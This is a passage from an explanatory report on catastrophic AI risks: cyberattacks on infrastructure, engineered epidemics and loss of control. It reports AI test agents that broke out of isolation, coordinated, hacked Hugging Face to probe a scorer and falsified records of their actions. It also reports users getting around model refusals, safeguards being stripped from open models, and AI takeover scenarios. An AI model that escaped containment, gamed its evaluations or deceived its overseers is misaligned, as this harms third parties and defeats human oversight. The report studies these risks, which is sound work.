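An attacker who wanted lasting damage would try to destroy the backups and machinery needed for recovery. Software can break machines, and around 2010 the Stuxnet virus damaged about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges used to enrich uranium. A replacement for a large grid transformer can take two years or more to arrive, so if an attack destroyed hundreds of transformers, reinstalling the software wouldn't restore power. Recoveries from past outages are good evidence about accidents and attacks that weren't designed to cause lasting damage, but much weaker evidence about an attack by an army that had also planned to obstruct the recovery.

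### What AI adds to an attack

AI could speed up the search for flaws. As in the spread example, the speed of that search can determine whether repairs keep up. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that the newest models did better on its hacking tasks than expected from the trend since 2024.

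In September AISI published results for an early version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026), the model completed a simulated supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A supply-chain attack reaches many victims through a supplier they share, as NotPetya did. Nobody had asked the models to attack, so the figures depend on how often they tried as well as how often they succeeded, and a model told to attack might succeed more often. However, the targets were simulated, and a real company would have staff trying to stop the attack.

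Criminals and spies already use AI to attack real targets. The Straits Times' *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* describes an attack on nine Mexican government agencies, in which one attacker gave tasks to Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and let them work out the steps. Between December 2025 and February 2026, the attacker compromised some 400 million tax, vehicle, patient and other records. In another case, a Chinese-speaking group used teams of AI agents to attack about 50 organisations worldwide, some of which ran critical infrastructure. In one month, the agents found more than a dozen previously unknown flaws in network equipment.

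That is about one new flaw every two or three days. Whether repairs could keep up would depend on how common the equipment is and how quickly its owners install updates. Neither case provides evidence of physical damage or a long outage, though someone who can secretly enter a network may also be able to disrupt it. Both attackers relied on models that AI companies run on their own servers, so the companies could cut off the attackers' access, and Anthropic banned the Chinese-speaking group's accounts. No company could cut off an attacker with a stolen or downloadable model in this way.

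### Military AI cyber agents

The most detailed argument that AI hacking could cause a catastrophe comes from Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*. A MAICA would be an AI system that plans and carries out cyberattacks for a military without human help. They argue that losing control of a MAICA would be worse than losing control of a drone, because a drone soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, while a MAICA could copy itself.

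States would probably aim AI cyberweapons at electricity, fuel and water, since threatening civilians gives a state leverage over its rivals. A small state might also want one that would retaliate automatically if an enemy killed its leaders, much like the Soviet Union's Dead Hand. Competition could lead states to deploy these weapons before testing them properly. If one then escaped, it might spread copies and fragments of itself across many countries. Surviving parts could replace those that defenders deleted, and defenders could not be certain they had found them all.

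Dubber and Lazar acknowledge that there is no public evidence that anyone has deployed a MAICA. They think AI tools can already do most stages of an attack with little or no help, but are still weakest at the last stage, in which the system decides for itself how to pursue its objective. Running one model across scattered machines would also be slow and hard to coordinate. They regard these as engineering problems that a rich state could solve within a few years. The intrusions of 2026 support part of this view, since they showed that AI agents can now divide a hacking job between them. But people still chose the targets, and the models ran on the AI companies' own computers.

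Dubber and Lazar dispute that AI systems are too fragile to operate alone for long. They argue that computer networks follow strict rules, which makes them easier to understand than a battlefield, and that WannaCry and NotPetya caused more than $14 billion in damage without adapting. They also dispute that defenders would notice such large programs moving around, because thieves have copied hundreds of gigabytes from big companies without anyone noticing in time.

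The second reply is weaker than the first. A thief has to move the data only once, but a large AI model has to keep running on expensive chips and electricity that somebody pays for. Most such chips are in data centres whose owners want to know what the chips are being used for. A smaller model could hide more easily but would be less capable. A MAICA that caused a blackout would also shut down its own copies in that area once the generators ran out of fuel. A long series of local attacks therefore seems more plausible than a single permanent blackout.

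### Faster repairs and more varied software

Defenders can use AI to find flaws too, and they have an advantage if they get the best models first. In August 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber to approved security professionals. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI said the model had found previously unknown flaws in the engine that powers Google's Chrome browser, and Google fixed them. Chrome updates itself, so one fix can protect billions of people.

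Other computers are much harder to protect. The owner of a water plant may have to stop the pumps to install an update, and so may put it off for years. AI that finds flaws faster helps the owner only if someone can also install the fixes faster. Until then, the same discoveries could help an attacker more than the owner.

Releasing updates quickly is also risky, as the CrowdStrike update showed. If CrowdStrike had sent it to 1% of the affected machines first and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Waiting, though, gives attackers more time to use a flaw that the update would have fixed. A sensible compromise is to wait longer for ordinary updates than for urgent ones, but CrowdStrike's engineers may well have thought the faulty update was urgent, because it was meant to collect information about new threats.

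More varied software would limit accidents. If the 30% of machines in the spread example were split equally among four unrelated products, a flaw in one would expose only 7.5% of all machines, too few for an outbreak to grow. Before AI, an attacker would have needed to do roughly four times as much work to reach the full 30%. An AI system that could easily find a flaw in each product would expose all of them again. Variety is therefore a better defence against mistakes than against a capable AI attacker, and it means more products to maintain. If many companies used the same AI model to write their software, seemingly unrelated products might even contain the same mistakes.

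Some defences work however clever the attacker is. Dubber and Lazar recommend dividing networks so that an intruder in a water plant can't reach the power grid, keeping manual controls that work without a network, and storing essential records on paper or offline. They admit that experts have given this advice for years and that many operators haven't followed it because of the cost.

### Food, water and medicine

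The greatest danger comes from a long loss of power, whether an attack causes it directly or computer failures lead to it. If the cloud failed but the electricity stayed on, most people would still have light, heat and running water. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that power generation, transport and food production used to work without computers but will come to depend on them completely, so that switching off the computers would leave people without food, heating or medicine. Nuclear plants and dams could also become dangerous without maintenance. Turchin and Denkenberger are projecting a trend, and they give no estimate of deaths.

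Hospitals would be among the first to suffer. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* reports that hospitals forced onto emergency procedures by a cyberattack stay on them for more than 24 days on average. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* describes a French hospital that cancelled operations because it couldn't confirm that its instruments were sterile, and failures of networked fridges elsewhere that affected supplies of blood products. Ambulances could usually take patients to another hospital in these cases, but in a national blackout the other hospitals would have the same problems, and patients who need dialysis or refrigerated insulin would be at risk within days.

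Water would also run short quickly, because cities need electricity to pump and clean it and to remove sewage. Food would last somewhat longer, but supermarkets depend on frequent deliveries.

The best-documented long blackout followed Hurricane Maria, which hit Puerto Rico in September 2017. Engineers took about 11 months to restore power to nearly everyone. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths in the first six months, about 0.09% of the population. The same death rate worldwide would kill more than seven million people. The storm caused some of the deaths, but Puerto Rico also received fuel, generators and engineers from outside, which would be scarce or unavailable in a global blackout. Seven million may therefore be far too low for a global outage of the same length.

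A much higher figure, that up to 90% of Americans would die within a year of losing the grid, goes back to a 2008 congressional hearing. The chairman of a commission on electromagnetic attacks suggested that the country might support about 30 million people, a tenth of its population, as a rural economy. This rough comparison with the past leaves out foreign aid and any repairs during the year, so it is a poor guide to what would happen if engineers could restore even part of the grid.

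There is a better estimate for farming. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf et al., 2024) modelled a global loss of electrical infrastructure and found that yields of the main crops would fall by 15% to 37% in the first year, and by 35% to 48% once farmers had used up their stocks of fuel, fertiliser and pesticides. People directly eat only a little over half of the calories in the world's crops, and most of the rest feeds animals or becomes fuel. In principle, people could make up for much of the loss by eating the crops they now feed to animals. But without normal fuel supplies or working payment systems, the grain might not reach the cities, and many millions of people could die even if the world had enough food.

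### Would dependence on AI make an outage worse?

Sienicki and Sienicki warn that AI could become another shared component whose failure brings down many organisations at once. A hospital, its suppliers and its insurer might buy software from three different companies without knowing that all three products use the same AI model. An outage at the model's developer would then stop all three products from working.

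Dependence on AI could also slow recovery. An organisation that loses its ordinary software can often run a copy on almost any computer, but the most capable AI models need specialised chips in large data centres. Smaller models that run on local machines could do some of the work. Human skills are harder to replace. Maersk kept most of its cargo moving in 2017 because its staff knew how to work without computers, but a company that had used AI to plan its shipments for 15 years might have nobody left who could plan them without it. Regular practice without AI would preserve some of that ability, but it costs money every year and helps only when something fails.

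AI would also help with recovery by diagnosing faults and writing fixes faster than people can. But the slowest part of recovering from CrowdStrike's update was visiting the machines it had crashed, which AI couldn't have done. AI might also be unavailable when engineers needed it most, since it depends on the same data centres, networks and electricity. A grid operator that plans to use AI after a blackout should therefore keep a model on site with its own power supply, as well as engineers who can work without the model if it fails.

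## Could AI help someone cause a deadly epidemic?

A contagious disease can spread around the world from one place, unlike the damage from a blackout or a drone attack, so a few people could in principle cause a global catastrophe by releasing one. AI could make this more likely in two ways. It might help people with little scientific training produce a known pathogen (a microbe that causes disease), which would increase the number of people able to start an epidemic. It might also help trained scientists, including those in a state weapons programme, make a more dangerous pathogen than they could have made without it.

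In an essay quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Amodei worries that if many malicious people had an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it". He adds that experts might be able to cause more destruction than before.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) divides the danger from terrorism into how often people attempt an attack, how often they succeed and how severe the result is. AI help for novices mostly affects the number of attempts and their success rate, while help for experts mostly affects severity. In an invented example, one group a year tries to start an epidemic, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. The chance of at least one success in 30 years is about 3%. If AI doubled both the number of attempts and each attempt's chance of success, that would rise to about 11%, but each epidemic would be no deadlier. The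 paper predicts that AI will increase attempts and successes, but calls greater severity only "a realistic possibility" because carrying out an attack would still be physically difficult. It adds that the effect could be smaller or much larger, particularly for biological attacks.

Past programmes suggest that expertise and resources matter a great deal. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people in a secret biological weapons programme. Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese sect with trained scientists, tried biological attacks in the 1990s and failed, then killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a government researcher with access to highly secure laboratories, had acted alone. But anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, so these attacks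 are weak evidence about epidemics.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Uplift is how much more a person can accomplish with AI than with other available tools. The best evidence on uplift for novices comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The study randomly divided 153 people, mostly undergraduates and all with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, into two groups. One group could use the internet and the best language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The other had only the internet.

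Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from a known genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks:

| Completed the core tasks | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
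| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The two groups had 4 successes among 77 people and 5 among 76, so the difference could easily be due to chance. With so few successes, the trial could also have missed a large effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

They then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that access to a language model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, so it could have made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely. People with language models also got further through most tasks, even when they didn't finish. The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where 69% of the language model group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group.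 Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial cannot establish how much a later model would help. It also cannot show what people with more training in using AI could do, since participants had only four hours of training with language models. In some ways the work was easier than a real attack. The researchers provided an equipped laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and didn't ask anyone to combine the results into a complete project. But participants had at most 156 hours and couldn't study at home or ask another person for help, while a determined attacker could spend years on the work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

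AI helps novices far more when the task is on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The models alone often did better still. On one test of laboratory troubleshooting, leading virologists averaged 22%, novices with AI 28%, and the latest models alone 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. A model that can answer such questions can evidently still fail to help a beginner complete the practical work.

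### Is practical skill the main obstacle?

Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist quoted in Hindustan Times, says that producing a deadly virus takes much more than putting genetic material into cells. Experiments fail, and people cannot learn to work out why from textbooks alone. Scientists call this know-how tacit knowledge, because people learn it by doing the work and struggle to write it down.

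Sceptics also point to obstacles outside the laboratory. RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) calls getting information from a model "one small step" on a long path, because an attacker would still need to obtain materials, make and test the pathogen, turn it into a weapon and release it. The Cipher Brief's *25 Years After 9/11, the Next Global Shock Could be Worse* (2026) argues that the complexity of a chemical or biological attack gives security services a good chance of noticing it. Very few people want to kill at random, and those who do rarely have the necessary skills.

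*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) attributes some of the failures in the trial to the language models, which often gave wrong advice, although the trial seems to support the sceptics. The researchers, from RAND and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, reread the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. In one core task, people had to choose materials and a method before they began the practical work. Only 29 of the 77 people with language models made a workable choice in their last attempt, and 12 of the 77 completed the task.

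If only those 29 people had a real chance, their success rate was about 41%. At that rate, about 25 of the 60 people who requested materials would have completed the task, instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because people who recognised good advice may also have been better at laboratory work. But it suggests bad advice was a large part of the problem, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. A repeat of the trial with current models might well find more uplift.

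Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), also writing for SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days or weeks, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They think the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills. In the trial, more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, which gives their argument some support. But over 90% of both groups failed to complete the core tasks, which shows its limits.

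Lack of practical skill is therefore a real obstacle, but a better model could partly make up for it with advice. Over 10 to 30 years, laboratory robots might also do work that now requires trained people. AI seems less likely to help someone obtain materials if suppliers refuse to serve them. AI could reduce the number of people a plot needs, leaving fewer for the police to notice, but security services can also use AI to look for suspicious purchases.

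### What experts could do with AI

People who already have a laboratory and the skills to use it face fewer of these obstacles. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London, quoted in Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, says that AI amplifies the expertise they already have. Experts interviewed for the article see this as the more immediate danger.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported five cases in which researchers in unnamed countries tried to use Claude for potentially dangerous work on viruses or toxins. Some found ways around the restrictions after Claude refused. One group was planning experiments on how a dangerous bird flu virus might adapt to mammals. Legitimate laboratories do similar work to prepare for pandemics, so these cases don't prove that anyone intended harm. They show why it is hard to block an expert without also blocking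 useful science.

AI can also design viruses. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI models trained on genomes to design 16 viruses that worked in the laboratory, all of which infect bacteria rather than people, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Researchers can quickly check whether a virus kills bacteria in a dish, but nobody can safely test how a new disease would spread through a human population. A state programme would face the same difficulty, and would also risk the disease reaching its own people. The experiment is good evidence that AI can produce working designs, but only weak evidence that it could produce a worse human epidemic.

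### The developers' own thresholds

Anthropic uses two thresholds that roughly match the two dangers. The first, CB-1, covers known weapons. *CB Threat Models* summarises it as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to make or obtain, and use, weapons that could do catastrophic damage. The second, CB-2, concerns new weapons.

In 2026 Anthropic changed the wording of its CB-2 threshold. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old version was about helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". To meet the new version, a model must be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording sounds considerably harder to meet.

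*System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, June 2026) treats Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. Anthropic called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models, and said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Under the old wording, Mythos 5 would arguably have crossed the threshold. In July Anthropic also treated Claude Opus 5 as CB-1 but not CB-2. It thought the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 would give "limited" uplift to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons, but was uncertain how much.

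OpenAI's 2025 framework has its own two levels, High and Critical. For biological and chemical threats, High means roughly that a model could help novices create known threats. Critical means that it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could do all the work itself. OpenAI (2026) rates GPT-6 Astra as Critical for hacking but only High for biological and chemical threats, as Notebookcheck reports.

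Both companies treat their best models as possibly useful to novices, and neither says that its models can replace the best weapons scientists. These are mostly precautionary judgements about models with their safeguards removed, not evidence that a novice has made a weapon. The trial by Hong and colleagues is a reason to doubt that the models of 2025 could have enabled a novice to make one.

Outside groups have only partly confirmed these findings. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that leading models could reliably write laboratory protocols for making viruses and bacteria. This supports the concern about knowledge but doesn't show whether a novice could follow the protocols. MCNAIR, an outside group, reviewed the public evidence for Anthropic's finding that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, had not reached CB-2, and noted that the finding depends heavily on labour-intensive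 evaluations. Outsiders cannot easily repeat such tests, and publishing every detail could help an attacker.

### The Belfer Center's study of an AI-enabled attack

In October 2026, researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center published a "pre-mortem", in which they imagine that a major AI-enabled terrorist attack has happened and try to explain how. Stephen Casper, one of the researchers, says in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that "major" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The researchers took these thresholds from laws on advanced AI.

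Casper thinks that "something's eventually going to happen", and that the risk will be credible within a year or two, if it isn't already. His forecast includes events much smaller than an epidemic that kills a million people. The study's threshold is 50 deaths, and a purely financial cyberattack could also qualify. Casper is less certain about biological and chemical attacks, because there has been no major incident and little open research. He mentions an alleged plot in India to make ricin, a poison that doesn't spread between people, but according to Digi24 it is unclear whether the chatbots' answers helped the suspects.

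Terrorists use AI for ordinary violence. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, in Homeland Security Newswire, reports a researcher's interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram, who described using AI to improve bombs and tactics. Their attacks were much smaller than the mass-casualty disasters that AI companies warn about, and they didn't involve disease.

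The Belfer researchers expect the attackers to use either an open-weight model, which they could download and run beyond its developer's control, or a poorly protected closed-weight model, which stays on its developer's servers. Casper says that removing an open model's safeguards costs at most a few thousand dollars, and that searching a popular sharing site turns up about 15,000 models already altered this way. RAND also found that the safeguards were cheap and easy to remove, and that the open models it tested were about as capable as the leading closed ones.

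For closed models, Casper recommends several layers of protection:

- Limit what the model can do, mainly by removing dangerous biological research from its training data.
- Train it to refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones. The best methods use more than a million hours of computing on specialised chips.
- Monitor requests, answers and longer sequences of actions.
- Watch for users who repeatedly ask about biological hazards, and restrict their access.

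He thinks these measures work well together, though not perfectly, and accepts that the first would make a model less useful for legitimate research. Many products may not meet this standard. In the study Zhang describes, about 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting potentially dangerous information despite the safeguards.

Casper estimates that open models are about six months behind closed ones. If this holds for biology, an open model could match the abilities of Mythos 5 by the end of 2026. The gap might be longer in biology, because developers can leave dangerous research out of an open model's training data. But someone could later train the model on that research, and safeguards on closed models would then do little more than delay misuse.

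### Defences that don't depend on the model

RAND recommends three defences besides controlling information: keeping dangerous materials from attackers, detecting misuse early, and responding quickly enough to limit an outbreak and identify whoever caused it. Keeping materials from attackers includes having companies that make DNA to order check the order and the customer. Such checks would stop some attackers whichever AI model they had used, though a state programme could make its own DNA. The United States introduced new rules for DNA orders in 2026, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*.

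Faster vaccines and better surveillance would help against attacks by states or terrorists and against natural epidemics. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab is meant to speed up medical research and prevent misuse. It has £100 million from the government, and OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million more. AI could design a vaccine in days, but people would still have to test, manufacture and deliver it while the disease was spreading.

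## Could people lose control to AI systems, or to those who command them?

The defences against an engineered epidemic depend on people still deciding what AI systems do. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down the systems that matter. AI with the wrong goals might take power for itself. Most people could also lose their influence even if AI followed its instructions perfectly, either because governments and companies gradually stopped needing them or because a small group used AI to seize power.

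### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and their plans take account of what power over people would gain them. Carlsmith divides the route from such systems to an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. In 2021 he gave each one a probability, assuming that the ones before it were true:

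| Premise | Probability | Chance that every premise so far is true |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Building ones that won't seek power is much harder than building ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
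| This grows until nearly everyone has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The argument relies on the idea that power, such as money, computing resources and freedom from interference, would help an AI system achieve almost any goal. The system would also achieve less if someone switched it off. Carlsmith contrasts a power-seeking system, which would work against people trying to contain it, with a nuclear accident, where the radioactive contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't resist the cleanup.

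Carlsmith was unsure about the third premise. Developers select AI systems by how they behave, without directly controlling their goals. A model penalised for lying might learn to avoid only the lies that developers can detect. But strong training against power-seeking might remove most of it, and ordinary tests should expose many faulty systems before release. A company would also need a reason to use a system it had doubts about. He thought some companies would find one, because they were overconfident or their competitors had gone ahead.

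The AI would find it hard to fulfil the fifth premise. It would need computing power, money and human or robot labour, and it would have to hide projects as conspicuous as factories. People would have their own AI to help defend them, and misaligned systems might compete with each other. However, people could lose control without any single system winning. Chimpanzees have no say in what happens to them, even though no one person rules them. People could end up in a similar position if many misaligned systems ran most of science and the economy.

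Carlsmith had little confidence in his total of 5%. The low and high values he tried for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and in May 2022 he raised his estimate to over 10%. He worries that splitting an argument into many steps can make the total too low. He also suspects that detailed visions of the future are usually wrong, and notes that most people he discusses the subject with already share his concern. Someone who now considers the first two premises certain and keeps his other figures gets about 10%. The main remaining uncertainties are whether developers can prevent power-seeking and whether everyone else could contain it.

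### Would a misaligned system seek weapons?

Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, argue that a system seeking power over the whole world would need military means. They define these broadly, as instruments that can kill an opponent or change its will without negotiation, so hacking counts. If a system's goal covers the whole Earth, its developers might switch it off, governments might resist it, and another team might build a rival with a different goal, so it has reason to acquire the means to defeat them all. This applies even to a system with a kind goal, because it couldn't protect everyone without being able to stop hostile AI. The paper compares such a system to Christianity and communism, whose followers fought wars for ideas meant to improve people's lives.

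They expect more violence if the leading system is only slightly ahead. A system far ahead of everyone might win with little visible force, but they doubt the lead would be that large. If 1,000 teams succeeded at random times within a year, the first would succeed only about eight hours before the second. They concede that most AI teams are not trying to build general AI, so the real gap would probably be longer.

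The argument depends on its assumption about goals. People mostly give AI systems limited tasks, such as fixing a program by Friday, and a system that pursued only such a task would have no reason to defeat a government. A military build-up would also attract attention that a weaker system would do better to avoid. Carlsmith points out that AI could gain power mostly by peaceful means, such as selling useful services.

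### The story told in *AI 2027*

The best-known account of how a takeover might happen is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025 for the AI Futures Project. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research, and China steals one of its models. By September 2027 OpenBrain has an AI system better than any human researcher. The company's staff find evidence that the system has been deceiving them, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using it.

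In one ending, the committee keeps using the suspect system because China is only months behind. The system designs a successor that serves the system's own goals, and the successor becomes indispensable to the government. The United States and China build robot factories in an arms race, until their AI systems arrange a peace treaty that secretly serves the systems' own interests. Once robots can run the economy without people, the AI kills humanity. In the other ending, the committee stops using the suspect system and builds ones that are easier to understand. People keep control, but a very small group holds most of the power.

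The story suggests an answer to the practical difficulties in Carlsmith's fifth premise. The AI doesn't have to build factories in secret, because two frightened governments build them and hand them over. But the first ending depends on a long chain of events, including a committee ignoring strong evidence and two rival AI systems cooperating.

In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. Measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. In the scenario, the AI that surpasses every human researcher arrives 29 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, it would arrive after about 45 months, around the start of 2029, though progress may have sped up since, as Amodei believes. This is a fairly good result for such a specific forecast, but accurate predictions of how capable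 AI would be in 2025 are only weak evidence that the scenario is right about what AI would later do with a robot army.

### The Hugging Face incident

The best real-world evidence so far about some of these premises came from OpenAI's agents in July 2026. The company was testing how well several models could hack. Each agent, a copy of a model working on one task, had to break into a practice program and retrieve a hidden answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were supposed to be cut off from the internet, and the company ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products because it wanted to measure what the models could do.

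Some of the tasks seem to have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed during the incident were among those 198. Many of the agents working on them kept trying, and they found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in roughly five days, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. One agent coordinated much of the earlier work by sending hundreds of assignments to others. During the attack, agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some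 private data.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents could already work out the answers by cheating, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. It made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores. Early reports had described a simpler motive, with Fortune (2026) writing in July that the agents had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's data.

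The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on July 12, for reasons the investigators could not establish. Hugging Face announced the break-in four days later. Agents kept breaking into OpenAI's own research systems until July 19, when a security alert led staff to investigate and begin stopping the tests. The next day, OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack.

People could have stopped it much earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI also says its current monitoring software would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but it had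 not been running such software on these tests.

The investigators took no payment, but they had only six days at OpenAI. There was so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and the agents often made mistakes. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from their report. The basic facts are still fairly secure, because OpenAI published much the same account even though it had every reason to make the incident look smaller.

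Similar incidents occurred that year. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Anthropic reported a fourth incident in September. OpenAI's agents also probed American government websites. These events led to the companies' pauses that summer and autumn.

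### Which premises do the incidents support?

They strongly support the claim that capable agents can act outside their instructions, even when their own reasoning identifies the action as out of bounds. Before the incident, Carlsmith had listed behaviours that should worry people if they appeared in early systems, such as breaking out of contained environments, gaining unauthorised access to resources and interfering with rewards. OpenAI's agents did or attempted all of these.

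Some evidence also supports the idea that AI systems will seek power as a means to other ends. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and passwords that might be useful to the group. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) adds to Carlsmith's argument the precondition that some systems will know that they are AI and whether they are in training or in real use. The agents at least reasoned in detail about how a test would score them. Agents falsified parts of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, though only on a small scale and to fool the scorer rather than people.

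The incidents also show that many agents can coordinate without anyone planning it, which makes the good behaviour of individual agents less reassuring. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after another agent gave it permission and a six-minute deadline. Others refused to join, and one described the attack as "clearly unethical". A safety test of a single agent could miss how it behaves when hundreds of others urge it on.

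The incidents provide much less evidence of lasting goals. The agents were trying to pass a test, and most of the activity stopped when their runs ended. A system that took over a country would have to pursue the same goal for months or years, probably through several generations of models. But some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, which is some evidence of lasting goals because the pursuit of a high score doesn't fully explain it.

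The agents also did not show that they could defeat a society. They got in each other's way, misunderstood the scorer and attacked companies that took days to notice them. They depended on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could stop them once it understood what was happening. Carlsmith's fourth premise requires over $1 trillion of damage, and this incident caused far less.

Ordinary safeguards would have helped a great deal. In a later test, the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI used the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT. But a company that runs tens of thousands of agents may still see rare behaviours, and it has its most capable models before the public does.

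OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", a term Carlsmith also uses. He gives several reasons why warnings may not be enough. People can recognise a problem without being able to solve it, and less careful developers may carry on anyway. More capable systems will also be better at predicting what people will detect, so incidents could become rarer even if the systems' goals had not improved. OpenAI is now training its models to stop when a task is impossible. If there are no similar incidents in 2027, the training may have worked, or the agents may have learned to avoid detection. Finding out which would require better monitoring, or tests that agents cannot recognise as tests.

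### When nobody needs people's work

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI system disobeyed. Governments and companies treat people well partly because of laws, elections and conscience, and partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI could do the work better and more cheaply, that need would shrink, and the protections people now rely on might weaken too.

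The process would start with ordinary business decisions. A company that kept human staff would have higher costs than a rival that used AI, so even a reluctant employer might have to replace them. Wages would fall, and more of the national income would go to the AI's owners. Governments in rich countries now get about half of their tax revenue from personal income tax and social security contributions, which fall mostly on wages. They would come to depend on AI companies for revenue instead, and might listen to those companies more than to voters. AI could also write much of the news and run much of the civil service, so people who wanted to reverse the trend would have to work through institutions that no longer depended on them.

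An invented example shows how AI could change a government's incentives. Suppose a government spends $15,000 a year on schools and health care for each worker's family, and the worker earns $60,000 and pays 30% of it, or $18,000, in tax. Even a ruler who cared only about money would pay for these services if people couldn't do the work without them. If competition from AI pushes the wage down to $20,000, the tax falls to $6,000 and the same spending loses money. The country may be much richer, so the government could easily afford the services, but it would need a reason other than money to provide them.

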